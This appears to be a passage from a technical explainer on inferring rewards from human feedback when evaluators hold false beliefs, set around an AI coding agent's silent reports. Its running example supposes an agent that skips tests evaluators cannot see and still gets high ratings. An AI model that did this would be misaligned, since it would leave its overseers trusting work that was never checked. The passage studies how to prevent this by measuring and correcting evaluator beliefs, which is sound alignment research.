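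The size of an error in the belief model also doesn't reliably predict how much it distorts the inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and inferred rewards from their behavior as if they had no such bias. The error in the rewards depended more on how much the false belief changed people's behavior than on how false it was. The learning algorithm can also introduce errors. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) explains that when the algorithm has to estimate what happened in a run, mistakes in its model of the environment carry over into those estimates and then into the rewards.

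### Learning beliefs and values together

Developers can't always infer both evaluators' beliefs and their values from the same feedback. In the test report example, even a developer who knows how much reading lowers a rating can learn from the ratings of 9.84 and 9 only that a tested fix is worth 10 and that the believed skip rate times the loss from skipping is 0.16. A belief of 2% and a loss of 8 fit, but so do 16% and a loss of 1, or 0.16% and a loss of 100. An evaluator who hardly cares about tests but distrusts the agent can therefore give the same ratings as one who cares a great deal and trusts it, and more ratings of the same kind would not distinguish them.

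Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behavior $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, so we couldn't infer what a person wants from their behavior alone, even if we knew what they would do in every situation.

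Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. One of the simplest explanations of any behavior is that the person wants nothing and just acts that way. Another is that they value each action for its own sake. The explanation that someone wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always plans as badly as possible is about as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs assumptions that it can't learn from people's behavior, about either what they want or how they reason.

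Methods that infer beliefs and values together have to make such assumptions. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, used Bayesian inference to estimate people's beliefs and values from their ratings of a robot. In a user study where the robot's appearance gave people mistaken beliefs about it, the method recovered their true preferences. They also showed that methods that ignore such beliefs can get preferences completely wrong. According to Shaheen and colleagues, these methods can even infer the opposite of what people want.

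The earlier choice between a patch and a rewrite shows how this reversal can happen. The evaluator thinks that 20% of rewrites fail, so they value a rewrite at +0.6. An algorithm might assume that the evaluator knows the true failure rate of 60%, and that success and failure are worth $+v$ and $-v$. It then solves $0.4v - 0.6v = 0.6$, gets $v = -3$, and infers that the evaluator wants the agent to break the program.

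Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, made the problem easier by learning beliefs first. They watched people act on tasks with known goals, inferred how those people believed their actions would affect the environment, and then used these beliefs to infer the goals of new tasks. It was important to have several known tasks, because with only one, an algorithm can explain any action by assuming the person thought it would lead straight to the goal. In a simulated grid world, this method learned accurate rewards, while a method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did much worse.

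They also tested the first step with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When software translated their controls into the moves they seemed to intend, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. This is good evidence that an algorithm can infer people's beliefs from their behavior well enough to be useful, but the beliefs were about a game's physics, and the study with people didn't test whether knowing those beliefs helps an algorithm infer what people value.

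### What measured beliefs add

A survey can supply the missing information. If the evaluator says they expect skipped tests in 2% of silent reports, dividing the product of 0.16 by 0.02 gives a loss of 8. The developer still has to assume that evaluators rate by the beliefs they report, since a survey answer is also behavior. People who make up a number when asked may not rate by that number.

The developer can check this with an exercise modeled on Reddy and colleagues' known tasks. Evaluators score silent reports under a stated rule, such as "a tested fix is worth 10 and an untested one 2". A score of 9.84 then implies that the evaluator sees a 2% chance that the fix is untested. The method is imprecise for small rates, because an error of 0.1 in the score moves the implied belief by 1.25 percentage points. But the developer could still tell whether an evaluator who reports a belief of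 2% rates as if it were 20%.

Giving a briefing to a random half of the evaluators is more informative. Suppose those without it believe the rate is 2% and rate silent reports at 9.84, while those with it believe the true rate of 30% and rate them at 7.6. The loss from skipping the tests is then

$$\frac{9.84 - 7.6}{0.30 - 0.02} = 8$$

The developer doesn't need to know the reading cost, and an error of 0.1 in one of the average ratings changes the inferred loss by only about 0.4. But the developer must measure beliefs again after the briefing. If evaluators moved only halfway, to 16%, they would rate silent reports at 8.72, and a developer who assumed they had reached 30% would infer a loss of 4 instead of 8. The calculation also assumes that the briefing affects ratings only by changing the believed rate, and that the two groups have the same values on average.

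### Correcting or calibrating

Calibration and correction both require measuring evaluators' beliefs, but they differ in what else they need and in how they fail.

| | Calibrating evaluators | Correcting in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| What it also needs | Measured behavior of the current model, and evaluators' time | A belief model, varied feedback, and full logs for the algorithm |
| After the model changes | New measurements and often a new briefing | New measurements of beliefs if evaluators have noticed the change |
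| Can teach the agent to run tests that evaluators can't see | No | Yes, if no ambiguity remains |
| Effect of a moderate error | Evaluators may prefer the wrong kind of report | Inferred values can be far too high, far too low or reversed |
| Can repair old feedback | No | Yes, if someone recorded evaluators' beliefs at the time |

Calibration is the safer default. Its errors do harm only when they put evaluators on the wrong side of a threshold, and a developer can test evaluators before using their feedback. The correction's main advantage is that it can distinguish runs that look the same to evaluators, but only if the algorithm has access to the full logs. A developer who has those logs can usually show evaluators the relevant line instead.

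Correcting for evaluators' beliefs in the algorithm makes more sense when the evidence is too long or technical for evaluators to use, or when the developer already has a large set of feedback and can't collect it again. Shaheen and colleagues point out another case, in which an evaluator who wrongly thinks an action is dangerous may keep stopping the agent from trying it, so watching the agent never corrects the belief. They argue that algorithms should model evaluators' beliefs, but they did not test a way to do it.

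Before training on corrected feedback, a developer should repeat the calculation for every belief that evaluators could plausibly hold. If those beliefs range from 1% to 4%, the inferred loss from skipping the tests is between 4 and 16 points. Anywhere in that range, the agent will still learn to run the tests if skipping them gains it less than 4 points elsewhere in the reward. If the conclusion changes within the range, the developer needs better measurements or more visible evidence. The developer can also check whether the inferred values are roughly right by collecting a few ratings of fixes with full logs.

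A developer who uses both methods has to update the belief model whenever a briefing changes what evaluators believe. Suppose evaluators learn that the true rate is 30% and lower their rating of silent reports to 7.6, but the algorithm still uses 2% as their belief. It then calculates the value of an untested fix as $(7.6 - 9.8)/0.02 = -110$.
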